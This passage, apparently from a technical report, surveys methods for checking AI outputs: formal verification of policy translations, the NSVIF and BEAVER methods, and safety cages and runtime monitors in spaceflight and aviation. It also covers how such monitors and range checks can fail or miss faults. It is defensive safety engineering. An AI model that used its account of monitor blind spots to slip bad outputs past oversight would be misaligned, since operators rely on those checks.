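Some of the disagreement also comes from the experiment's design. Under the instructions, the rule had to keep to the text's literal wording, while the program had to include limits that the text only implied. Models that follow instructions more closely might therefore disagree more, which could help explain the newest pair's result. The study can't separate this effect from real translation errors.

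A passed proof is weak evidence too, because Dafny checks the program against the rule, not the document. If both models translate "at least 18" as "over 18", the proof passes. The study had no expert translations for comparison, so the 59.3% measures agreement, and the share of correct translations is unknown.

Some proofs passed for reasons that had nothing to do with reading the document correctly:

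- In an earlier setup, both models received the same list of limits, already extracted from the text. The proof passed at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, since there was almost nothing left to disagree about.
- One program didn't check any limits and simply called the rule it was supposed to match. A separate check of the program's text caught this.
- One rule that passed was so strict that no patient could ever satisfy it.

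*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, proposes a related test that needs only one starting translation. A model translates a sentence into logic, back into ordinary language, and into logic again, and a solver compares the two logical versions. The test has a similar weakness, because if the first step turns "at least 12 months" into "more than 12 months", the later steps may preserve the error.

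### Choosing a translation that errs on the strict side

A rule that decides who gets leave can be safe without matching the policy perfectly. If it is slightly too strict, some employees have to ask a person, but nobody gets leave by mistake. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) uses this idea to choose between competing translations of a policy.

Suppose a language model proposes both months > 12 and months ≥ 12. A solver can prove that the first is stricter, and that they differ only for someone with exactly 12 months. The method then asks a language model only whether an employee with exactly 12 months qualifies under the policy. The rule becomes too lenient only if the model wrongly answers "yes", since a wrong "no" leaves it too strict. With more candidates, the method starts from a strict rule that satisfies the policy and loosens it one step at a time until the model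 answers "no".

Experts reviewed the results for 20 security requirements at AWS and found that none of the chosen rules was too lenient. Choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe rule in 5 of the 20 cases. When the same model judged each complete formula instead of the differences, the chosen rule was also unsafe in 5 cases, and in 6 others the model rejected every candidate. The method still depends on the model's "yes" answers. Among another 152 requirements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, and there may be more because they inspected only the cases that an automatic judge had flagged.

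### Code for counting and a judge for tone

Many instructions mix rules that a program can check with rules that need judgement. For example, if an instruction is "Write a reassuring note of at most 50 words that mentions the valve", a program can count the words and search for "valve", but it can't easily tell whether the note is reassuring.

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built a checker called NSVIF that splits such instructions up. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines neural networks with explicit logic. It works in four steps:

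1. A language model lists the constraints and writes a formula that connects them, here "short enough and mentions the valve and reassuring".
2. The model sorts them into those that code can check and those that need judgement.
3. It writes a short program for each constraint of the first kind and a question to a language model judge for each of the others.
4. The solver Z3 combines the results according to the formula.

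They tested it on 820 pairs of an instruction and an output. The output followed the instruction in 391 pairs and broke it in 429. All the methods below used the model GPT-4.1:

| Method | Misses (of 429) | False alarms (of 391) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 347 | 2 | 69.1% |
| Judge with an automatically optimised prompt | 41 | 173 | 67.1% |
| Judge that debates the case in several roles | 117 | 60 | 78.9% |
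| Separate constraints, each with a judge | 81 | 49 | 84.0% |
| NSVIF | 23 | 18 | 94.8% |

The judge alone passed 81% of the bad outputs, often because it estimated the number of words instead of counting them. Splitting up the instruction prevented most of these misses, and checking the countable constraints with code prevented most of the rest.

All 23 of NSVIF's remaining misses occurred because GPT-4.1, when running a checking program, retyped the output inexactly instead of copying it, and the altered version met the constraints. Ordinary software could prevent this by passing the original text directly to the program. Of the 18 false alarms, 12 were wrong verdicts by the judge.

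The benchmark suits this method, since eight of its ten constraint types are countable and the other two are topic and tone. The judge would have to check a rule such as "the note must not endanger the operator", so NSVIF would be no more reliable on it than the judge. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may differ for newer ones.

A weak model can make NSVIF perform worse than a judge alone. With GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF had an F1 score of 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the judge. The small model put at least one constraint in the wrong group in 508 of the 820 instructions. It then tried, for example, to check whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

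Telling a model which constraint failed also helps it correct its output. Su and colleagues tested this on nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. When NSVIF identified the broken constraint, GPT-4.1 produced a passing output for all nine in fewer than five rounds. When told only that something was wrong, it still failed on three after 15 rounds.

### Bounding the probability of a bad response

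The methods so far check one output at a time. A language model can give many different responses to the same prompt, and a developer may want to know before deployment how likely an unacceptable one is. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on that probability. The results below come from the November 2026 revision of the paper, which was first posted in December 2025.

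The method, also called BEAVER, needs a test that passes or fails each complete response. The probability of a response s, written μ(s), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If P is the total probability of all responses that pass, then

sum of μ(s) over responses found to pass ≤ P ≤ 1 − sum of μ(s) over responses found to fail.

The gap between the two limits is the probability of everything not yet examined. In an invented example, a model that advises the pipe's operator gives these as its three likeliest responses:

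| Response | Probability | Test | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | | | 0 | 1 |
| "Keep the valve shut." | 0.50 | pass | 0.50 | 1 |
| "Open the valve fully." | 0.20 | fail | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| "Call the engineer." | 0.15 | pass | 0.65 | 0.80 |

After three responses, P must lie between 65% and 80%, and the 15-point gap is the total probability of the untested responses. If the developer requires a pass rate of at least 90%, the second response is enough to show that the model fails, because it lowers the upper limit to 80%.

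BEAVER finds the most likely responses by building a tree of partial ones. At each step, it takes the most probable unresolved response. If that response is complete, BEAVER applies the test. If not, it runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and adds the extended responses to the tree. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other method of this type can resolve everything above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model. The limits are valid at every step, so the developer can stop at any time.

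### BEAVER's results

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They combined ordinary requests with system prompts designed to provoke bad responses, and drew 300 such prompts for each task. A prompt counted as "risky" if the pass rate was provably below 90%, and as "safe" if it was provably at least 90%. In the two larger tasks, models had to complete computer code without introducing a security flaw, or continue a text without becoming toxic:

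| Model | Code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER left 46% of the code prompts undecided, even though responses were limited to 32 tokens. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, and Wadhwa and colleagues leave longer responses to future work. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt in these tasks.

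An alternative method draws responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. With the same budget, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as this method in the toxicity task and 1.2 times as many in the code task, and it ran the models less often.

This comparison doesn't show that BEAVER is better than ordinary sampling, which estimates the pass rate from the share of sampled responses that pass. The budget of 2,500 runs per prompt is enough for about 78 responses of 32 tokens. If 40 of them passed, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 62%, far below 90%, so sampling would also clearly show that the prompt is risky. BEAVER's advantage is that its limits are certain to contain the prompt's true pass rate, while a confidence interval can miss it.

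Certainty about one prompt doesn't extend to others, so a claim about many prompts is again statistical. In a third task, models had to avoid revealing email addresses from a leaked collection. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the hostile prompts they could have drawn are risky for each of the five models. Those prompts were meant to provoke leaks, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. The limits also apply only to the tested weights and to responses drawn with the model's unaltered probabilities. Calculating the limits requires those probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

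### The guarantee depends on the test

BEAVER bounds the probability that a model's response passes a chosen test, and the test can be wrong. In the toxicity task, the test is Detoxify, a trained classifier, and a response fails if its score reaches 0.5. When BEAVER certifies a pass rate below 90%, it proves that more than 10% of the model's responses would reach that score, not that those responses are toxic. If Detoxify gives harmless comments high scores because they mention a religion, as early versions of Perspective API did, those comments lower the certified pass rate.

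One such error can make the result misleading. Suppose the valve in the example above is a drain that operators are supposed to open fully, so the second response is good advice and the test wrongly failed it. The true share of acceptable responses is then between 85% and 100%, which is entirely above BEAVER's range of 65% to 80%, even though the calculation contains no mistake.

The other tasks use more explicit tests, but these also have gaps. The code test looks for listed patterns of insecure code, so it misses flaws that aren't on the list. The privacy test searches for 3,294 known email addresses, so it would miss an address written with "at" instead of the @ sign.

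A test of a numeric output can be exact. If the model has to write a pressure setting, for example, a correctly written range check can serve as the test, and BEAVER then bounds the probability that the setting falls between 0 and 20 bar. Constrained decoding could force every completed setting into that range, but BEAVER would show how often the unconstrained model goes outside it.

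## How deployed systems handle out-of-range outputs

When the pipe's range check flags a setting of 23 bar, the valve still needs a command. The plant's software can respond in six ways:

| Response | What the valve receives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the output | nothing new | the system has to manage without an answer |
| Pass it with a warning | 23 bar | somebody has to notice the warning and act in time |
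| Clip it | 20 bar | a faulty value now looks normal |
| Ask the model again | a later setting | delay, and more chances for a bad output to get through |
| Switch to a back-up | a setting from a simpler controller | less precise control and a second system to maintain |
| Stop | a shutdown command | the whole process halts |

### Dropping, clipping and stopping

Dropping an out-of-range output works best when nobody urgently needs it. If a filter drops a harmless note, the operator loses only the information in it. Dropping a pressure setting is riskier because the valve keeps operating without a new setting, usually at its last position.

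Clipping never makes a number less accurate if the right value lies within the limits. If the right setting is 5 bar, clipping 23 to 20 reduces the error from 18 bar to 15. But clipping hides the fault, as with LASER's running times, and it sets the pressure to the highest permitted value just when there is reason to distrust the model. A fixed low setting may be safer. There is also no equivalent of clipping for the operator's note.

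Stopping a system is only as safe as the state it stops in. A pump can usually stop safely, but a spacecraft that cuts its engines keeps drifting towards its target, and an air taxi has to land before it can stop.

### Asking the model again

Retrying after an out-of-range output helps only if the model can produce a different output for the same input, as a language model that samples its tokens can. An ordinary numeric network returns the same output each time.

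With an exact range check, repeated requests cost only time. If each attempt has a 90% chance of landing in range, independently of the others, all three attempts fail once in 1,000 cases. With a semantic filter, repeated requests can also defeat the filter. Suppose a prompt leads a model to write a bad answer 99% of the time, and the filter misses 5% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The chance that the user receives a bad answer depends on the number of attempts:

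- With one attempt, it is about 5%.
- With up to three attempts, it is about 14%.
- If the system keeps trying until something passes, it is about 83%.

The filter is equally accurate in all three cases, but every retry adds another chance that a bad output gets through. A system that retries therefore needs a limit on attempts and a fallback response for when it reaches that limit. Su and colleagues found that telling the model which rule it broke can also make the next answer less likely to be bad.

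### Defaults in software libraries

Guardrails AI's library lets a developer choose the response separately for each check. Besides the default `noop`, which only logs the failure, the documented options include:

- `exception`, which raises an error that the application must handle
- `filter`, which removes the failing field from a structured output and keeps the rest
- `refrain`, which returns nothing
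- `fix`, which for a range check substitutes the nearest limit
- `reask`, which sends the request back to the model.

A developer can also supply a function that runs when the check fails. A switch to a back-up controller would have to go in that function, since the people who write a library can't know what a particular plant has available.

Data-validation libraries offer a similar choice for whole tables. Databricks, a data-processing platform, documents three responses to a row that breaks a rule in a pipeline: keep the row and count the violation (the default), drop the row, or make the update fail. Making the update fail protects everything downstream, but one bad row can hold up thousands of good ones. Dropping rows can distort later statistics. If 99 pressure readings are 10 bar and one is 30, the average is 10.2 bar, but it falls to 10 when the high reading is dropped. If that reading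 was real, dropping it removes the event an engineer would most want to find.

The Databricks default, like `noop`, lets the bad value through. This is convenient while a developer is still working out sensible limits, but it gives no protection.

### ECSS's safety cage

The ECSS machine learning handbook covers these choices for spacecraft in more detail. It recommends putting the model inside a safety cage, which is conventional software or hardware that blocks or replaces outputs outside set limits. The idea predates current machine learning. One of the handbook's earliest examples, a railway signalling system called Elektra that was described in 1991, used a separate set of rules to check the commands from the main logic.

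The cage has to act before the system reaches a catastrophic state, so its rules take effect in a warning zone around the safe region. An intervention can either prevent a change, such as by refusing the command for 23 bar in the pipe, or force one, such as by opening a relief valve. Designers have to avoid making the cage so restrictive that the model becomes useless, or so permissive that it lets a dangerous output through. For each type of failure, the handbook recommends asking which intervention would limit the model least and be easiest to build.

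The handbook prescribes a full stop for propulsion pipes, which is stricter than clipping and allows no such compromise. This strictness is justified because a suggestion of 23 bar is evidence that a sensor, the model or the software between them has failed, and the same fault could make the next setting wrong even if it is in range. But the handbook doesn't specify what has to stop. If only the AI system stops, something else has to control the pressure, and if the propulsion stops, the spacecraft may be unable to manoeuvre. An engineer has to decide what should stop before writing the rule.

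### A moving range for docking

ECSS's docking example uses a milder response. If the image model's estimate of the distance to the target falls outside the Kalman filter's range, the cage raises an alarm.

The handbook gives no figures, so suppose that the filter predicts a distance of 100 metres with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and that the image model's normal errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. If the errors are independent, the difference between the filter's prediction and the model's estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres. Three standard deviations either way gives a range of 98.5 to 101.5 metres. An estimate of 104 metres would raise the alarm, although the same estimate might have been acceptable a minute earlier.

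If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of estimates from a healthy model will fall outside the range. At one estimate a second, that is a false alarm roughly every six minutes, and a craft that backed away each time would struggle to dock. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one in 19 months if successive errors were independent. Real errors would tend to come in runs because consecutive images look alike, so false alarms would be more frequent than that. The rule would also delay the response to a real fault by two seconds.

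In the handbook's design, the alarm goes to the spacecraft's fault-handling software, which either falls back on the other sensors or performs a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. Engineers correct the image model only after the craft has returned to normal operation.

The handbook also suggests applying the cage only close to the target, which avoids false alarms on the long approach. The distance measurement used to switch the cage on should come from another sensor, not the image model, because a large overestimate by the model could keep the cage off when the craft is already close.

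### Keeping the rejected output

Whenever the cage rejects an output, ECSS recommends logging the inputs and outputs of both the model and the cage. A system that keeps a rolling record can also save the values from just before the rejection. Without these records, an engineer would know that the cage had rejected an output but could not rerun the model on the readings that led to the rejection.

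Spacecraft have little storage and sending data to the ground is expensive, so their designers must choose what to record. The handbook suggests counting invalid outputs and tracking how close valid ones come to the cage's limits. If the pipe's settings rose gradually from 15 to 19.5 bar over a month, this record would reveal a problem before the first alarm.

### Switching to a back-up

A back-up controller keeps the process running, but ECSS warns that the system may pass through unsafe states while control switches from the model to the back-up.

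Switching from a model to a back-up controller can break a limit even when the settings before and after the switch both satisfy it. Suppose the pressures in two pipes may differ by at most 4 bar, and the model has set them to 16 and 14 bar when the back-up takes over and sets them to 8 and 6. If the first pipe responds faster, it can reach 8 bar while the second is still at 14, a difference of 6 bar. The back-up therefore has to lower the pressures together or in small steps, and someone has to check the intermediate pressures as well as the final ones.

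The switch also takes time. If the pressure can rise by 0.5 bar a second and the back-up needs four seconds to take effect, the plant has to switch at 18 bar to stay below 20. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) say in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* that ASTM F3269-21, an aviation standard for this arrangement, leaves such thresholds to the designer. They also warn against switching back and forth too often. A plant could require the model's settings to stay below 17 bar for a minute before returning control to the model, so that a setting hovering around 18 bar doesn't cause a switch every few seconds.

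For the second-highest class of critical software, ECSS advises limiting what the model and the cage share, including power supply and memory, because a single power failure could otherwise disable both the model and the back-up.

### More machine learning as the safeguard

ECSS also advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". A second learned model can fail in its own ways, and it may fail at the same time as the first. If both were trained on images of a sunlit target, for example, both may misjudge the distance to a target in shadow. Conventional software is also easier to qualify for use in space.

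The rest of the handbook is less strict. Its lunar lander example lists a second learned model as an option, although it describes a classical algorithm as preferable. The handbook also recommends checking whether incoming data resembles the training data, and this check may rely on statistics learned from the training data.

The main argument for learned monitors is that some outputs have no useful independent range. Grens (2026), in *Safety Cages for Reliable Machine Learning*, studied a model for the Ariel space mission that extracts the spectra of exoplanet atmospheres from changes in starlight. Nobody has the true spectrum to compare with, and a wrong one can look entirely plausible. The thesis, from Delft University of Technology, therefore tested a cage that watches for signs of unreliability:

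- how uncertain the prediction is
- whether the input falls outside the range of conditions in which the model is reliable
- how strongly particular training examples influenced the prediction.

Rejecting a small share of the data significantly reduced prediction error. No single sign caught every kind of failure, so the cage had to combine several signs.

Rejecting predictions at random would leave the average error about the same, so the reduction shows that the signs carried information about the error. Some of the remaining predictions may still be bad. If 90 predictions have an error of 1 and ten have an error of 10, the average is 1.9. Rejecting five of the bad ones lowers the average to about 1.5, but five errors of 10 remain. Astronomers can accept a few large errors in a large dataset more easily than an engineer can in a pressure controller, and can also leave out the rejected spectra.

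### A monitor on a test aircraft

Torens and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tested a monitor in flight for a learned model that looks for people on an air taxi's landing site. A small drone stood in for the taxi and mannequins for the people. The monitor compares the flight conditions with the ranges for which the engineers designed the model:

- height between 20 and 50 metres
- speed up to 10 metres a second
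- camera tilted by no more than 10 degrees.

The drone made 12 flights and recorded 6,993 images. The team labelled 587 of them, chosen at random, and compared the model's detections with the labels:

| Images | Share of detections that were right | Share of people found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 51% |
| Only those within the ranges | 96% | 87% |

The engineers set these ranges by hand, so the result supports simple checks more than learned monitors. The size of the gain also depends on the test plan, in which six of the 12 flights were deliberately outside the ranges. On an ordinary day, with few images outside the ranges, the same filter would improve the average much less. Torens and colleagues don't report how many of the 587 images the filter removed.

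A second monitor measures brightness, saturation, contrast and the amount of edges in each image. On the last flight, the team covered the lens with three layers of adhesive tape to imitate a faulty camera. The edge measure was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others, so a threshold between those values would separate the two groups. The other three measures barely changed. The test covered only one kind of fault, and a milder blur might be harder to detect.

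Even within the permitted ranges, the model missed 13% of the people. The monitor can't detect those misses because nothing about the flight or the image is unusual. The drone could hover and take more pictures, but if the model missed somebody because of their clothes or posture, it might miss them in every picture.

When the monitor rejects an image, the system also has to distinguish "no valid answer" from "nobody there". If software discards the model's output and then counts zero people, the air taxi could land on someone. In the German Aerospace Center's design, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and the pilot always sees the image itself. A counter shows how many rejections occurred in the last 30 seconds, which helps the pilot decide whether to abort. The monitor wasn't connected to the autopilot during the test flights, so they didn't test an automatic response.

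### EASA's guidance

The aviation agency EASA allows for both a back-up and a warning. In its March 2024 concept paper, the agency suggests monitoring the machine learning component's output, disabling the AI system if necessary and recovering through a traditional back-up. Where relevant, users may also be able to switch off the function so that wrong outputs don't distract them. The monitor may have to be independent of the model.

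The paper treats a monitor as a way to reduce the risk that remains when developers may be unable to explain a model fully or show that its training was adequate. A monitor can't make up for a missing safety assessment, so a manufacturer that added a range check would still have to analyze what happens when the check fires.

Other objectives in the same guidance, which Torens and colleagues quote, are to monitor whether inputs are within their specified range and distribution, whether outputs are within theirs, and whether the model's confidence is high enough. The pipe's check covers only outputs. Under the guidance, developers should also record operating data and warn users about unsafe conditions early enough for them to act.

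EASA's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation are not yet binding. The agency proposed them in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. As of September 2026, it had not yet responded to the public comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) released a draft of the next concept paper, which extends to operations where the human user is remote or absent. A warning is of little use there unless someone can receive it and act in time. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role with training, alerts and a means to override and recover.

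### When a warning is better than dropping

How much the person matters can be calculated. Suppose a flag is right with probability p, so the flagged output is bad with probability p and good with probability 1 − p. Using a bad output costs L, and losing a good one costs C. The recipient of a warning rejects bad flagged outputs with probability h and good ones with probability g. The expected cost per flagged output is then:

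- pL for passing it without a warning
- (1 − p)C for dropping it
- p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)gC for passing it with a warning.

The warning's first term covers bad outputs that the recipient uses anyway, and the second covers good ones that the recipient needlessly rejects. With p = 0.1, C = 1, h = 0.9 and g = 0.2, the costs are:

| Cost of using a bad output (L) | Pass | Warn | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
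| 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 1.18 | 0.90 |

Warning beats dropping when

L/C < (1 − p)(1 − g) / (p(1 − h)),

which is 72 here. It beats passing when L/C > (1 − p)g / (ph), which is 2. For this recipient, a warning is therefore the cheapest response whenever a bad output costs between 2 and 72 times as much as a lost good one.

If h = g, the recipient can't tell good flagged outputs from bad ones. The loss from warning is then (1 − h) times the loss from passing plus h times the loss from dropping. This weighted average is never below the smaller of the two losses, so warning is never better than both passing and dropping.

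This is why a warning does not help with the valve. An actuator that ignores the flag has h = g = 0, which is the same as passing, and software that rejects everything with a flag has h = g = 1, which is the same as dropping. A warning helps only if its recipient has more information, such as a second filter that is more accurate than the first or an operator who can check a pressure gauge.

The formula leaves out the time the recipient spends reading and checking each warning. In the middle row, warning gives a loss 0.52 lower per flag than dropping, so dropping is better if that time adds a loss of more than 0.52 per flag.

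The two kinds of error can also differ greatly in severity. In ECSS's lunar lander example, firing the engine too late probably causes a crash, while firing it too early wastes fuel. A flagged estimate that would delay firing therefore has a much larger L than one that would trigger it, and a good design may handle the two differently.

### How people respond to warnings

Assuming that h is 0.9 is optimistic. Hospitals have long experience with both kinds of response. Many infusion pumps have a soft dose limit, which a nurse can override after a warning, and a hard limit, which the nurse can't. *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps to Improve Medication Safety in Critically Ill Patients* (Rothschild, Keohane et al., 2005) found that such pumps had no measurable effect on serious medication errors. It attributed this partly to poor compliance, since nurses could bypass the pump's list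 of drugs and limits altogether.

An override rate alone doesn't give h, because overriding a false alarm is the right thing to do. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. They studied about 157,000 alerts that appeared while clinicians were prescribing drugs. If an inappropriate override counts as a bad output that somebody used, their figures set an upper limit on h:

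| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides that were appropriate | Highest possible h |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.6% | 53% | 66% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 24% |
| Patient allergies | 77.4% | 92% | 78% |

Clinicians followed 47.4% of all alerts and wrongly overrode 24.7% (47% of the 52.6% they overrode). If every alert they followed was correct, they acted on 66% of the correct alerts (47.4 out of 72.1). The share is lower if some of the alerts they followed were false alarms.

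Clinicians overrode kidney and allergy alerts almost equally often, but most of the allergy overrides were sensible and most of the kidney overrides were not. How often a plant's operators dismiss warnings therefore doesn't show whether the warnings work, so the plant also has to examine a sample of the dismissed ones.

The most favourable reading of these figures puts h at 66% and g at 0. With p still at 0.1, warning then beats dropping only if L is below about 26 times C. For the kidney alerts, the limit is about 12 times C. Clinicians deciding on a prescription may behave differently from operators watching a pipe, but these results do not support the assumption that people catch nine in ten bad outputs.

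p may also affect h. When nine in ten flags are false alarms, people have good reason to expect the next one to be false too. A better filter could therefore both raise fewer false alarms and make people take its warnings more seriously.

The pumps' two limits would also suit the pipe. Between 18 and 20 bar, the plant could warn the operator that a setting is unusual but let them confirm it, since they may know better. It could block everything above 20 bar, with no override, because a mistake there could burst the pipe.

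### Faults in the check itself

All these responses depend on a check that fires when it should. The "not a number" value passes a test for "below 0 or above 20" and fails a test for "between 0 and 20", so the second form is safer. Clipping has a similar problem. In Python, three ways of writing the same clip treat this value differently:

| Clip | Result if z is "not a number" |
|---|---|
| `max(0, min(20, z))` | 20 |
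| `max(0, min(z, 20))` | 0 |
| `max(min(z, 20), 0)` | "not a number" |

Every comparison with a "not a number" (NaN) value is false, so each function returns its first argument. The first version therefore sets the pipe to its highest permitted pressure after an arithmetic fault. Testing for NaN before the clip avoids this.

A "not a number" value can also disable a range check whose limits move. If a Kalman filter supplies the limits and accepts one such measurement, its next prediction and the limits also become "not a number". A test for "below the lower limit or above the upper one" will then not fire until somebody resets the filter.

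A range check catches a wrong unit only when the number falls outside the limits. One bar is about 14.5 pounds per square inch (psi), so if the model starts to answer in psi, a setting of 15 bar becomes 218 and fails the check, but a setting of 1 bar becomes 14.5 and passes. One megapascal is 10 bar, so if the model answers in megapascals, every number is ten times too small. The check then passes all the settings that were within the limits, and also the forbidden 23 bar, which becomes 2.3. Storing the unit with the number and checking both would prevent this.

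ECSS lists mismatched number types as another failure mode, for example a 32-bit number where the software expects 16 bits. Suppose the model gives pressure in pascals, so that 23 bar is 2,300,000. An unsigned 16-bit number can't exceed 65,535, and if the software keeps only the last 16 bits, the value becomes 6,240, or about 0.06 bar, which is well within the limits. If the check reads this shortened copy while the valve receives the original, the check approves a setting that can burst the pipe. The check should therefore read the same value the valve receives.

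Correctly rejecting an output can leave the controller without a new command. If the software rejects the setting of 23 bar and the valve holds the last one, 15 bar, the pipe is safe until the downstream valve shuts and the limit falls to 8 bar. The held setting passed its check earlier, but it is now 7 bar too high, and no new output arrives to trigger another check. The software has to keep comparing the held setting with the current limits, and it needs a timer that hands control to the back-up if no valid setting arrives within a few seconds.
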